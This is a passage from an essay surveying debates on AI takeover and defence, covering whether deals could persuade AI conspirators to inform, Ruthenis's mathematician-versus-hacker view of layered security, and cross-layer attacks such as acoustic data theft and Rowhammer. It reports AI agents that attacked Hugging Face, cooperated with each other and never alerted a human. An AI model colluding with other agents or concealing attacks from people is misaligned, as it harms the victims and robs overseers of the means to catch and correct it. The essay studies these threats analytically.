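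Finnveden supported offering deals to AI systems, but doubted that people would credibly offer large shares of future resources, and thought people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. He expected the conspirators to try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. Davidson conceded that superintelligent systems would probably become competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not. But he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity, and that an AI that gains little from each additional unit of resources might accept a modest one.

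None of this is experimental evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated with each other, and the investigators found none that alerted a human, which gives Finnveden's view some support. But nobody had offered those agents anything for informing, so we can't tell how well such offers would work.

### Mathematicians and hackers

In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a running collection of his short posts, Ruthenis traces many of these disagreements to two ways of looking at the world. He pictures the world as a stack of layers, such as cells, minds, governments and computer systems. Someone with a mathematician's view considers each layer approximately solid, so the task is to build something secure within each one. That means writing provably secure code, teaching people to resist manipulation, vaccinating them and designing good institutions. On this view, the work is very difficult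 but doesn't have to be redone.

On the hacker's view, every layer of a system has weaknesses, including the layers that make up its defences. A hardware fault can defeat code that has been proven correct. An attacker can sabotage the supply of vaccines, or get around a policy by compromising the officials who carry it out rather than by finding a loophole. Security then means finding and fixing weaknesses indefinitely.

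A good mathematician could reply that "defend the hardware" is just another requirement. Ruthenis accepts this, but thinks it doesn't cover attacks that don't look like attacks within any single layer. In his example, an attacker steals data from a computer with no network connection by changing the speed of its hard drive and recording the sound with a microphone. A hardware expert would see no harm in a microphone beside the machine, and a software expert would see no harm in the drive changing speed.

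The number of possible combinations gives some idea of how hard it is to check them all. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A defender who examines each component separately misses every attack that depends on a combination. Most combinations are harmless, so these counts don't measure how many attacks exist. But they help explain why experts who each know one part can overlook attacks that combine several parts, and why Felten's security people disliked even harmless anomalies.

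Ruthenis favours the hacker's view. He concludes that it is almost impossible for anything less than a superintelligence to build a system of any real complexity that would withstand a superintelligent attack. People often compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, and joke that the human could still flip the board. Ruthenis thinks the superintelligence would be the one to come up with a move like that.

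A commenter on his post questioned the evidence about hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in the cells next to them. The commenter argued that such attacks require so much detailed knowledge of the particular machine that they are nearly useless in practice, and that success against one machine doesn't carry over to another. The commenter admitted relying on another commenter's expertise, but the argument is consistent with the evidence from evolved circuits, which were also sensitive to small differences in hardware. So attacks that cross layers may be plentiful but hard to repeat across the whole world.

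Ruthenis doesn't apply the strong conclusion to present-day AI. In a 2026 post, he wrote that the current type of AI could become superhuman at hacking without limit, but that the pinnacle of hacking is "just not that scary". He thought it could cause a very bad global disaster but not literally end the world. His earlier claim was about a superintelligence that can combine weaknesses of every kind, not only those in computers.

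Another reply objected that most people want to know how much each measure changes the odds, not whether the world can be made perfectly secure, and that the mathematician's methods can improve those odds even if some leaks remain. This fairly describes Buterin's proposal, which he sums up as armouring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it's available, but notes that we deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful systems at any time are trustworthy.

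How much defences help depends on how likely a catastrophe was to begin with. Suppose a package of defences cuts the odds of a catastrophe to a third of what they were. Someone who began at 50 percent, or even odds, should now say 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. Someone who began at 90 percent should say 75 percent, and someone who began at 99 percent should say about 97 percent. The last person has little reason to spend years installing filters and verifying code if the same effort could delay the dangerous system instead. Buterin is far more hopeful about defence, but he also wants to slow down superintelligent AI, to give people more time to build defences.
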